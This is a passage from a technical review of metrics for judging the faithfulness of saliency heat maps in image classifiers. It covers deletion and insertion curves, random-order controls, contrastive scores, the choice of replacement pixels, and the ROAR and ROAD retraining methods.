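A milder form of this problem affects averages over correctly classified images. Halving every probability on map A's curve would reduce its area to 0.15 without changing the curve's shape. Dividing each curve by its starting probability removes the difference. The starting level is one reason to avoid comparing scores from different datasets. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), the insertion score of RISE was 0.978 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 0.61 on the small photographs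 of CIFAR and 0.50 on ImageNet. Scores for the same network can also differ between papers. Grad-CAM's deletion area on ResNet-50 is 0.12 in the RISE paper and 0.31 in that of Englebert and colleagues, who replaced the removed pixels with blurred ones.

The RISE paper reports an insertion score of 0.7267 ± 0.0006 on ResNet-50. The ± 0.0006 is the variation over three runs with new random masks, so it does not measure how much the score would change with other images.

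Englebert and colleagues combine the two metrics by subtracting deletion from insertion, as the evaluation of CCE did. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16 this gives 0.58 − 0.18 = 0.40. This is much better than chance, because a random order has an expected difference of zero when both tests use the same replacement value, as theirs do. The reverse of a random order is also random, so its expected insertion and deletion areas are equal. The expected difference need not be zero when deletion uses a constant and insertion a blur, as in the original procedure. The single number also does not show which of the two tests a map did well on.

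### Average drop and increase in confidence

The main alternative shows the network one masked image instead of a sequence. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), in *Grad-CAM++*, used it to compare Grad-CAM with their own variant, which weights the gradients separately at each position. The usual version scales the heat map to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it and runs the network on the result. If $Y_i$ is the probability of the class for the full image $i$ and $O_i$ the probability for the masked one, then over $N$ images

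$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \frac{\max(0,\,Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}, \qquad \text{increase in confidence} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[O_i > Y_i]$$

A good map has a low drop and a high rate of increase. Both metrics test whether the highlighted parts are sufficient, so they are closer to insertion than to deletion. Unlike deletion and insertion, they depend on the heat values as well as the ranking. For example, squaring every value in a map leaves its deletion and insertion scores unchanged, but it darkens the masked image and may well increase the drop.

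Some papers also report a win rate, which is how often one method's drop is smaller than another's. *SS-CAM* (2020) reports win rates of 49.8% and 47.8% for its two versions against Score-CAM, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Average drop has a serious weakness, because a map that is fully hot everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect drop of zero. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) shows this with a sham method called Fake-CAM, whose average drop on VGG-16 was 0.15%, against 26.13% for the best genuine method. Fake-CAM also had the highest rate of increase, at 45.51%. A barely visible change to an image raises the probability about as often as it lowers it, so a rate near one half may mean very little.

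Published values conflict on which of the two original methods is better. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) ranks them in the opposite order from Chattopadhay and colleagues on the same photo collection, VOC 2007. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) also find the opposite order in *AgroVisNet*, using photographs of diseased crops.

| Study | Images or network | Drop, Grad-CAM (%) | Drop, Grad-CAM++ (%) |
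|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhay and colleagues | ImageNet | 46.56 | 36.84 |
| Chattopadhay and colleagues | VOC 2007 | 28.54 | 19.53 |
| *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* | VGG-16 | 66.42 | 32.88 |
| *Integrated Grad-CAM* | VOC 2007, VGG-16 | 49.47 | 60.63 |
| Mandal and colleagues | Crop diseases | 41.52 | 61.62 |

Differences in how the studies scaled or masked their maps could explain the reversal. In the crop study, Grad-CAM produced the broader maps, which keep more of the image visible.

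### The random-order control

A deletion area of 0.30 is hard to interpret without the score an uninformative map would get on the same images. Removing pixels in random order gives that score. The RISE table doesn't include this baseline, so it shows which of four methods did best but not how far any of them was from chance.

Mandal and colleagues did include a random order. Their small network assigns photographs of radish, potato and pointed gourd to 12 healthy or diseased classes with 99.52% accuracy, and its heat maps convincingly highlight damaged leaf tissue. They scored the maps on 200 test images and the random order on 50.

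| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Random | 0.225 | 0.902 |

On deletion, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both did worse than the random baseline in the last row. Without that baseline, a reader might have taken 0.340 for a respectable score and concluded that Grad-CAM++ was slightly more faithful than Grad-CAM.

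Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the evidence is spread over it, so removing a compact hot region leaves much of the diseased texture in place. This could explain why the maps score poorly. Removing parts of the image in random order damages the texture everywhere at once, which could explain why it scores better than the maps.

Their other experiments suggest a further cause. Adding noise to the test images reduced accuracy to 67% at the third of five noise levels and to 20% at the fifth. Pixels replaced at random look much like noise, so the control may lower the probability by confusing the network rather than by removing evidence. A fairer control would be as coarse as the heat map, which could be done by shuffling the cells of the 14 by 14 grid before enlarging it or by flipping the finished map. If the maps score better than that control but worse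 than scattered pixels, the areas they highlight matter more than other areas of the same size.

The authors instead rely on insertion to conclude that the highlighted region is enough to support the decision. The lead over random order is only 0.03, the two groups of images differ in size, and the authors report no measure of variation. There was also little room for a larger lead, because random order scores 0.902 out of 1. The network kept more than 90% of its accuracy at four of five levels of blur, so it may recognise many leaves before insertion restores any pixels. The authors also say that the average drop favours the maps over the control, but the table doesn't include a drop for the control.

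The random rows should have roughly equal scores if both tests use the same images and replacement value, because a random order has the same expected area in each. The scores are 0.225 and 0.902, so deletion and insertion almost certainly used different replacement values, although the paper mentions only a blurred one.

A useful control uses the same images and settings as the heat maps and averages several random orders for each image. Comparing the two image by image shows whether the maps beat chance on most images or only a few.

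### Why the two metrics disagree

Insertion and deletion can disagree even when a map is perfect. Suppose the photograph of two spoonbills has four regions, the two birds and two patches of background. One toy network gives "spoonbill" a probability of 0.9 if at least one bird is visible, and another does so only if both are. Otherwise, each gives it a probability of 0.1. A map that ranks both birds above the background puts the regions in the best possible order for either network.

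| Network | Deletion, map | Deletion, random | Insertion, map | Insertion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bird is enough | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Both birds needed | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The map looks better on insertion for the first network and better on deletion for the second. One bird is enough for the first network, so the probability rises when the first bird is inserted but falls only when the second is removed. The second network requires both birds, so its probability falls when the first is removed but rises only when the second is inserted. The raw areas therefore depend on both the quality of the map and how the network combines evidence. The random columns help separate these two effects.

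*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out ones on insertion, because a broad map brings in helpful secondary information early. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, found that broad maps also do better on insertion in networks that label every pixel of an image, so they use insertion only as a supplementary check. The ImageNet results in the 2021 survey fit this pattern. RISE, whose maps are smooth, had the best insertion score (0.50, against 0.28 for DeepLIFT). DeepLIFT, which traces contributions back through the layers to single pixels, did better than RISE on deletion (0.014 against 0.044, where lower is better).

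Englebert and colleagues also found that gradient methods score well on deletion but poorly on insertion. They consider the good deletion scores trivial, because gradients pick out the pixels to which the output is most sensitive, and changing those pixels disturbs the output. The poor insertion scores show that the same pixels are not enough to produce the class. They also found that context, such as the mountains behind a barn, matters more when it is removed than when it is inserted, and concluded that a single heat map cannot represent both kinds of importance.

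*Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an artificial one. This is a fair point about the first few steps, where a good map should produce most of its effect. But deletion ends with an empty image, so its later steps lose this advantage, and the score weights every step equally. Reporting both scores, each beside its random control, keeps more information than reporting only one or their difference.

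### In what sense the metrics are causal

Each point on a deletion curve comes from an intervention. If $f_P$ is the network's probability for P, $x$ the original image and $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ batches of replacements, the measured effect is

$$f_P(x) - f_P(x^{(k)})$$

Nothing else changed between the two runs, so the edits caused the difference. This result applies only to one network, one image, one replacement value and one sequence of edits.

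The fall at a single step depends on which regions have already been removed. In the spoonbill example, removing the body lowers the probability by 0.2 if the beak is already gone and by 0.3 if the reeds and water are gone. Four regions can be removed in 24 orders, and a deletion curve follows one of them. A steep curve shows that this order destroys the prediction quickly, but it does not show whether removing other pixels first would have done so just as fast.

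The heat map only sets the order in which pixels are deleted or inserted. Scoring a Grad-CAM map with a causal metric does not turn its averaged gradients into measured effects. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a smaller deletion area as a sign of "a more causal explanation", and *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) says deletion measures how well a map "represents the cause for the prediction". Both phrases suggest that the prediction has one cause, which the map captures to some degree, whereas the experiment measures how fast the probability falls as pixels are deleted in the map's order.

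As with the masked CT scans, the edits change the image, not the scene, so they provide no evidence about causes in the scene. Even if covering the road lowers the probability of "car", the network might still correctly classify a car parked in a meadow. The test doesn't settle this because the edited photograph shows a car above a grey patch, and the network was not given a photograph of a car in a meadow.

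## Scoring whether a heat map explains the contrast

Deletion and insertion measure the probability of P, so they score answers to "Why P?". They can give the wrong map the better score when the question is "Why P, rather than Q?". Suppose P is spoonbill and Q is flamingo, and two edits change a network's logits as follows.

| Image | Spoonbill logit | Flamingo logit | Fox logit | Probability of spoonbill | Margin |
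|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Body removed | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0.26 | 2 |
| Neck removed | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |

Removing the body lowers both birds' scores by four points. Fox overtakes them and the probability of spoonbill falls sharply, but spoonbill's margin over flamingo does not change. Removing the neck lowers the probability less but eliminates that margin. Deletion therefore ranks the body first when it is measured on the probability and the neck first when it is measured on the margin.

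The areas under the curves show the same reversal. If the two effects add up, removing both regions leaves logits of −2, −2 and 0. The deletion area for the probability is then 0.37 for a map that ranks the body first and 0.47 for a map that ranks the neck first. For the margin, the areas are 1.5 and 0.5, respectively. Lower is better in both cases, so a researcher who used only the standard probability metric would discard the neck-first map, which explains the contrast better.

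### Scores that involve Q

The simplest repair is to delete pixels in the usual way and record the margin. The blurring tests of Wang and Wang and Eriksson and colleagues used a close relative, the probability of P when only P and Q are allowed to compete:

$$\frac{e^{y_P}}{e^{y_P}+e^{y_Q}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(y_P-y_Q)}}$$

This relative probability depends only on the margin, so for a single image both scores rank edits in the same order. The rankings can differ when the scores are averaged over images, because a few very large margins may dominate the average margin, while the relative probability levels off at high confidence.

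In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, Xie, Li and colleagues instead use the contrastive score $p_P(1-p_Q)$, which falls if P loses probability or Q gains it. CAUC (contrastive area under the curve) is the area under this score as the pixels above a heat threshold are removed, and lower is better. CDROP (contrastive drop) is based on the fall in the same score, adjusted for how many pixels the map highlights, and higher is better.

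A third option is the plain difference between the two probabilities. The table applies all three to the spoonbill example.

| Score | Complete image | Body removed | Neck removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative probability, $p_P/(p_P+p_Q)$ | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Difference, $p_P-p_Q$ | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Product, $p_P(1-p_Q)$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the relative probability is completely unaffected by the body. The difference still ranks the neck first, but it also scores the body highly, because both probabilities shrink when the probability of fox rises. The product cannot distinguish the two regions.

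The product has this problem whenever Q starts with a low probability. Xie and colleagues' main example is a photograph to which ResNet50 gives a probability of 0.839 for cello and 0.021 for violin. The factor $1-p_Q$ starts at 0.979, so unless the probability of violin rises a lot, the score mostly tracks the probability of cello, much as ordinary deletion does. They scored three maps for cello on this photograph.

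| Map for cello | Pixels above the threshold | CAUC | CDROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasted with violin | 2,377 | 0.023 | 0.505 |
| Contrasted with all the other top classes | 7,686 | 0.033 | 0.364 |
| Ordinary | 12,402 | 0.033 | 0.309 |

The map made for the violin question does best on both scores. But this result comes from one photograph, and the number of deleted pixels differs fivefold between the maps.

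### Sorting scores by the question

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose the metric to fit the user's question. They classify questions by whether the question names an alternative and by granularity, meaning whether it concerns a single class, such as sports car, or a group, such as cars. Existing metrics mostly cover questions about a single class with no alternative, so the paper proposes four more.

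Computing the metrics involves blacking out the hottest 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and taking the area under the resulting curve. Let $p_c(x_\alpha)$ be the probability of class $c$ after the hottest fraction $\alpha$ of the pixels is blacked out, $\Delta_c = p_c(x)-p_c(x_\alpha)$ the fall in that probability, and $\bar\Delta_G$ the average fall over the classes in group $G$.

| Question | Metric | Quantity under the curve |
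|---|---|---|
| "Why sports car, not convertible?" | CCS | $p_P(x_\alpha)-p_Q(x_\alpha)$ |
| "Why sports car, not other cars?" | CGC | $\tfrac12(\Delta_P-\bar\Delta_G)$ |
| "Why car?" | PGS | $\bar\Delta_G$ |
| "Why car, not truck?" | CGS | $\tfrac12(\bar\Delta_G-\bar\Delta_H)$, where $H$ is the other group |

Higher is better for all four metrics. CCS deletes pixels according to the map for the reverse question, "Why Q, rather than P?". If that map is right, it marks the pixels that favour Q, so deleting them should maintain or increase P's lead, whereas deleting the evidence for P over Q should shrink it.

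An uninformative map can therefore easily score well on CCS. In the spoonbill example, a map that highlights empty sky leaves the difference at 0.73, while a map that correctly finds evidence for flamingo can raise it to 1 at most. So a random order is essential as a control, and even then the score doesn't distinguish pixels that favour Q from pixels that don't matter. CGC would be a better measure. If the group contains only Q, CGC equals half the fall in $p_P-p_Q$, and it deletes pixels according to the map for the question actually asked.

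### What the experiments compare

Elisha and colleagues tested ten explanation methods, five on two convolutional networks and five on two vision transformers, with images from ImageNet and two other photo collections. They used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, to sort the classes into groups of at least five. P was the most probable class, and Q was the next most probable class in the same group. IIA accumulates gradients across several layers of the network, integrated gradients does so along a path from a blank image, and SHAP divides the credit for an output among the pixels. The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet are below.

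| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | CAUC × 1,000 (lower is better) | CDROP × 100 | CCS | CGC | PGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 11.41 | 3.16 | 7.85 | 25.07 | 5.38 | 46.17 |
| Score-CAM | 14.59 | 3.22 | 8.40 | 22.10 | 4.40 | 41.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.73 | 3.29 | 8.15 | 22.64 | 4.52 | 42.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.45 | 3.35 | 7.54 | 13.48 | 2.68 | 27.64 |
| SHAP | 20.29 | 3.46 | 5.63 | 15.91 | 3.32 | 33.16 |

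CAUC ranks the methods in the same order as ordinary deletion for both convolutional networks on all three collections. This fits the suspicion that the product mostly measures the probability of P. The order under CCS differs from deletion's only by two swaps of neighbouring methods. These rankings give little support to Elisha and colleagues' conclusion that the existing metrics are insufficient, since anyone choosing a method by deletion would also have picked IIA.

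The experiment also omits the most important comparison for contrastive maps, which is between the CCS scores of an ordinary Grad-CAM map and a contrastive one. For each metric, the researchers adapted every method to the metric's question, for instance by explaining the difference between the scores of P and Q. The results therefore rank the methods but can't show whether adapting a method to the question improves its map.

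The group scores have a problem too. Probabilities sum to one, so the average fall across a group of five or more classes cannot exceed 0.2, or 20 on the percentage scale the table seems to use. The same limit applies to CGS. But PGS reaches 46 and CGS about 36, so the published formulas cannot have produced these values. Perhaps the code adds up the probabilities in a group instead of averaging them.

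Elisha and colleagues also infer from the higher PGS and CGS values that groups are easier to explain than single classes, and from CCS exceeding CGC that one alternative is easier than many. Neither inference is sound, because the four metrics measure different quantities and their values, such as a PGS of 46 and a CCS of 25, cannot be compared.

### The case against CAUC, CDROP and CDS

Their main objection to CAUC is that its threshold assumes a map is zero over most of the image, but some methods, especially for transformers, give nearly every pixel some heat. Deletion may then affect only a small part of what the map highlights, and maps with different spreads of values become hard to compare. The cello example makes this objection plausible. The problem is easy to fix by removing the same fraction of pixels for every map, as their own metrics do, and keeping the rest of the score.

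The objection to multiplying is harder to follow. Elisha and colleagues are right that a low starting value for Q causes trouble, because Q then hardly affects the score. But they say the trouble is that CAUC comes out misleadingly low, even for a map that suppresses Q well. A low CAUC is good, and removing the evidence for P over Q should raise Q, not suppress it.

They also object that CDROP, which shares these features, ranks IIA only third, although IIA's maps look focused and contrastive. This argument is circular. They take the look of the maps as evidence of faithfulness, but a faithfulness metric is useful because its scores can contradict how a map looks. IIA is also earlier work by several of the same researchers.

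Elisha and colleagues have a stronger case against the class deviation score (CDS), which Wang and colleagues introduced alongside their contrastive method CCE. CDS divides the fall in P's logit by one plus a measure of how far the scores of all the other classes have shifted. Elisha and colleagues point out that it has no separate term for Q. In the spoonbill example, if the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between softmax probabilities over flamingo and fox, removing the body scores 1.50 and removing the neck 0.92, so CDS ranks the wrong region higher. CCE's own high score, 5.96 on ImageNet with ResNet-50 against 4.43 for the next best method, is unsurprising because when CCE answers "Why P?", it searches for an image that lowers P's logit and holds the others still, which is nearly the definition of CDS.

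### How contrastive maps fare on each kind of score

Contrastive maps do clearly better on scores that compare P with Q. In an example from Wang and Wang, a network mistook a photograph of a black-footed albatross for a northern fulmar, giving albatross a probability of 0.221 and fulmar 0.731. Blurring the pixels that counted against albatross in the ordinary Grad-CAM map lowered the probability of albatross to below 0.05, because many of those pixels supported both birds. Blurring the pixels that counted against albatross in the contrastive map raised albatross to 0.835 and lowered fulmar to 0.002, so the relative probability of albatross rose from 0.23 to over 0.99.

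The averages show the same pattern, though less dramatically. Eriksson and colleagues found nearly the same advantage for the runner-up's regions when they made the rest of the image black or filled it with the average colour instead of blurring it. The advantage also appeared with two other ways of building the map.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, ran deletion on the margin, removing concepts instead of pixels. They split the late activations of a ResNet50 into ten recurring patterns per class, estimated how much each pattern contributed to the margin, and removed the patterns in order of estimated contribution. For beagle against English foxhound, several patterns strongly raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled in the margin, as with the spoonbill's body. One pattern from the beagle set favoured foxhound.

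Across 202 class pairs, removing the top two patterns in the contrastive ranking moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing random patterns did. The contrastive ranking's advantage over a ranking by ordinary importance was clearest for patterns that favoured Q.

All of these tests give contrastive maps the advantage that Eriksson and colleagues objected to, because the map and the score use the same comparison. This is clearest in Visser and colleagues' case. If only a linear layer separates the patterns from the logits, removing a pattern lowers the reconstructed margin by that pattern's contribution to it. Non-contrastive maps get the same advantage from non-contrastive scores. In Wang and Wang's nudging experiment, the plain logit gradient did better when the score was the logit.

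Contrastive and ordinary heat maps get similar results on ordinary scores, though the contrastive ones do slightly better in some tests. In Wang and colleagues' insertion and deletion tests, Contrast-CAM scored better than Grad-CAM on both networks. On VGG-19 it had a deletion area of 12.57 against 14.65 and an insertion area of 48.39 against 44.87, while on ResNet-50 the gaps were under one point. These scores are weak evidence that a map explains the contrast, because a Contrast-CAM map can look much like an ordinary one when Q is a distant class such as golf ball.

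CASE also tied with Grad-CAM on the fall in P's probability. It lost comparisons on VGG but significantly outperformed LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM on ConvNeXt.

The tests that Williamson and colleagues ran do not settle whether CASE finds the features that distinguish P from confusable classes. Their overlap test never alters the image, and their confidence test records only the probability of P. The missing experiment would cover CASE's hottest pixels and record P's margin over each confusable class.

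### Recording both scores

To compare heat maps fairly, first fix the question, including a rule for choosing the contrast class Q, and then measure the quantity the question is about. For "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", that quantity is the margin between the two class scores. The ordinary Grad-CAM map should be tested the same way, because a contrastive map that beats only a random order may add nothing to the ordinary one. Two maps and two scores give four numbers to report, each beside its random control.

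Visser and colleagues found that their margin curves could reverse direction partway, once the deletions moved from evidence for one class to evidence for the other. A late recovery in the margin can then hide an early fall when both are combined in the area under the curve. It helps to also report the fraction of pixels removed before Q first overtakes P. In the spoonbill example, if a tie counts as the end of P's lead, P loses its lead after one region is deleted using the map that starts with the neck, and after two using the map that starts with the body. This fraction also has the same scale for every image, unlike the margin.

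The ordinary score should appear next to the margin because the margin ignores every other class. With the body removed, the network gives fox a probability of 0.71, so a margin of 2 between two birds it no longer predicts is weak evidence about why it classified the original image as a spoonbill. Recording the top class at every step would show when a third class has taken over.

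## Choosing what replaces the removed pixels

When a third class such as fox becomes the top prediction during deletion, the network may have lost its evidence for the two birds, or the replacement pixels may look like part of a fox. The second explanation is possible in every deletion test because a convolutional network requires a value at every position of its input grid. "Removing" a pixel therefore means giving it another value, which also carries information. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) notes that the replacement values can push a network towards particular classes, such as checkerboard.

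### What can fill the gap

| Replacement | What the network receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black or another fixed colour | The same value at every removed pixel | Flat shapes with hard edges |
| Average colour of the training images | Usually a flat grey | The same |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the region | Colour and rough shape survive |
| Noise | Random values | Fine texture that photographs lack |
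| Patch from another photograph | Genuine photographic content | Evidence for some other class |
| Inpainting | A guess based on the surrounding pixels | May paint the evidence back in |
| Masked tokens | Nothing for that patch | Works only in transformers |

The last option comes closest to real removal. A vision transformer represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and patches influence one another through a step called attention. Blocking attention to a token takes its patch out of the computation. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids the problem in another way, by generating images of synthetic birds from which a whole part can be removed.

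*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring in segments of an image and found that giving each segment its own average colour hides less from the network than using one colour throughout. Average colours hide even less when the segments are smaller, because a small segment is nearly uniform to begin with.

Blücher and colleagues also distinguish replacements that ignore the rest of the picture, such as a fixed colour, from those that depend on it, such as inpainting. They associate the first kind with causal interpretations because it breaks the link between the removed region and its surroundings. Inpainting keeps that link, so it may restore a removed beak that is predictable from the rest of the bird.

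### A linear model with two features

The choice of replacement can decide which map wins even in the simplest possible model. Take the score $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ and an image with $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 0.9$, which gives 1.3. Replacing feature $i$ by the value $r_i$ lowers the score by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. The table compares two sets of replacement values.

| Replacement values | Fall from removing feature 1 | Fall from removing feature 2 | Deletion area, feature 1 first | Deletion area, feature 2 first |
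|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.775 | 0.525 |
| 0 and 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.975 | 1.125 |

If both features are replaced with 0, feature 2 matters more, and the map that ranks it first has the better (lower) area. If feature 1 is replaced with 0 and feature 2 with 0.8, feature 1 matters more, and the other map has the better area. Both choices are defensible. Zero could stand for black, and 0.8 could be the average value of feature 2 in the training images, for example if it usually lies in a bright sky.

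A map based on the plain gradient ranks feature 1 first because its weight is larger, while a map that multiplies the gradient by the input ranks feature 2 first. The choice of replacement therefore determines which method looks more faithful. Scoring the margin instead doesn't remove this dependence, because it only changes each weight in the formula to the difference between P's weight and Q's.

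### Two propositions about the best method

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) try to prove a general version of this for linear models. Their first proposition covers replacement by zero, where removing feature $i$ lowers the score by $w_i x_i$ at that step and every later one. The lowest deletion area therefore comes from removing the features with the largest $w_i x_i$ first. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion (the sliding window) and RISE all produce this ranking in a linear model, so they correctly conclude that all four methods are optimal.

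The second proposition says that if the test *adds* random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, the optimal methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The proof in the appendix gets the direction wrong. The noise averages ½, so adding it to feature $i$ raises the expected score by $w_i/2$ for the rest of the test. If $u_i$ is the feature altered at step $i$ of $d$, the total over all steps is

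$$d\,f(x) + \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}$$

Features altered early are counted most often, so those with the smallest weights should come first. In the example, altering feature 1 first gives expected scores of 2.3 and then 2.8, while altering feature 2 first gives 1.8 and then 2.8. Ordering features by the plain gradient puts the largest weight first, which is the worst possible order.

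The paper's experiments also use noise differently, replacing the pixel instead of adding to it. The expected fall is then $w_i(x_i - \tfrac12)$, and in general neither the plain gradient nor gradient times input ranks features by this quantity. The paper's broader claim still holds despite the error, since the formula $w_i(x_i - r_i)$ shows that the best ranking depends on the replacement.

### Lost evidence or a strange image

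Replacing pixels can also produce an out-of-distribution image, one so unlike the training images that a deep network's output becomes erratic. When the probability of P falls, the cause may therefore be either lost evidence or the unusual image. Linear models avoid this problem because they treat every input the same way.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the evidence, but the original network could not use it because it had not been trained on such pictures.

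The problem starts well before 90% of the pixels are removed. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) plots a network's internal representations of 100 bird photographs during deletion and insertion, alongside those of 500 unaltered photographs. With 40% of a photograph blacked out, its representation was already far from the unaltered group. The representations of blurred photographs also moved away, though apparently less far. These plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so the distances are only a rough guide.

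How strange an image looks to a person is also a poor guide to choosing a replacement. Blücher and colleagues tested two ResNet50 networks that had been trained differently. One lost confidence quickly when grey patches covered the image, while the other still confidently recognised heavily covered pictures. The second network's training had included elaborate distortions, and the researchers suggest it had learned to ignore flat patches. Filling the gaps with pieces of other training photographs caused a steep loss of confidence, although each piece was natural by itself.

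### Rankings under 11 replacements

Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for over 15 explanation methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet images, using a ResNet50. They tried 11 replacements:

- zero, the average colour of the dataset, its median colour, the average colour of the image, and a random colour
- two kinds of random noise
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
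- two scrambles of the image's spatial frequencies

The ranking of the methods by deletion changed substantially from one replacement to the next, while the ranking by insertion was much steadier. On a vision transformer, with nine replacements, the deletion ranking was just as unstable and the insertion ranking was somewhat less steady than before. The replacements tested did not include blur, the usual starting point for insertion.

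The linear model gives no reason to expect the steady ranking that seems to favor insertion. In that model, the best order is the same for insertion and deletion, so both should depend equally on the replacement. To explain the difference, Picard and colleagues measured how far the network's representation of the altered image lay from that of the nearest training image at each step. They report that 80% of the insertion score comes from strongly out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score comes from images close to the training data.

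Their explanation is that insertion starts from a very unusual image and rewards any map that restores a more typical one in a few steps, whatever replaces the removed pixels. This is plausible, and it would fit the finding that broad, smooth maps do well on insertion. The 80% figure is less precise than it sounds, because it seems to be a cut-off chosen for the comparison, marking the steps that supply 80% of each area. The paper gives no distance at which an image starts to count as out-of-distribution.

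The researchers then compared the replacements on two requirements. A good replacement should remove information, which they measured by how far the network's logits fell, and it should keep the images close to the training data. None of those tested did both, and the ones that removed more information produced stranger images. For several of the tested replacements, the network confidently named a class even when the replacement filled the whole image.

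Picard and colleagues argue against filling the removed pixels by inpainting. They use the well-known example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow first, so deletion removes the snow first, but the inpainting model paints more snow in its place. The probability of "husky" hardly changes, and the correct map gets a bad score. In another of their examples, two very different maps led to nearly the same inpainted picture, so their deletion scores would be similar too.

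### A replacement made for each network

They propose computing a blank image for the particular network. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. Their method fixes the strengths $r$ at the average for the dataset and adjusts the phases $\varphi$ to minimise

$$\big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer. If the output of $f_\ell$ reaches zero, each logit equals that class's constant term. This is useful for a contrastive score because the blank image's margin is then only the difference between two constants, with no visual evidence for P or Q.

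Picard and colleagues found that this replacement offers a better compromise than the 11 others. That result follows partly from the design, since the method suppresses the activations that produce the logits, and they use the logits to measure information removal. They also concede that the optimisation may not find the best image. A user has to repeat the optimisation for every network, and the nine networks they show produced visibly different blanks. The method makes the complete blank neutral, but a deletion test pastes pieces of it into a photograph, where those pieces may not be neutral. The paper does not show that this replacement gives more accurate rankings, which would be hard to do without a true map for comparison.

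### Retraining on altered images

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), which makes the altered images familiar.

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the hottest fraction of each image, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
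4. Repeat with other fractions. A good map should make accuracy fall sharply.

One test of retraining used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a deliberately bad ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell early as features were removed, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features (75%) were gone. On photographs, rankings from the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random ones.

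Retraining removes one confound but changes what the test measures. Suppose a lesion and a printed letter on CT scans each reveal the diagnosis, and the original network uses only the letter. A correct map marks the letter. ROAR deletes it, the new network learns to use the lesion, and accuracy stays high, so the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and that redundant features can keep accuracy from dropping. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset.

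*GANMEX* also adapted ROAR to contrastive maps by training a separate classifier for each pair of classes on images altered using that pair's map. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, so the approach suits only small sets of classes.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies another flaw, which is that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map deletes the object, and the new network can infer the answer from the position of the grey patch. In the paper's experiment on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a network trained only on the outlines of deleted areas reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures.

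### Filling gaps so that they are hard to see

Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed pixels harder to detect and requires no retraining. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, then adds slight noise. Since neighbouring pixels may also be missing, the method solves for all the removed pixels at once.

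Rong and colleagues checked whether eight explanation methods kept their ranking when the test removed the lowest-scoring pixels first instead of the highest-scoring ones, and when it skipped retraining. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order.

| Comparison of rankings | Fixed colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest first and coolest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
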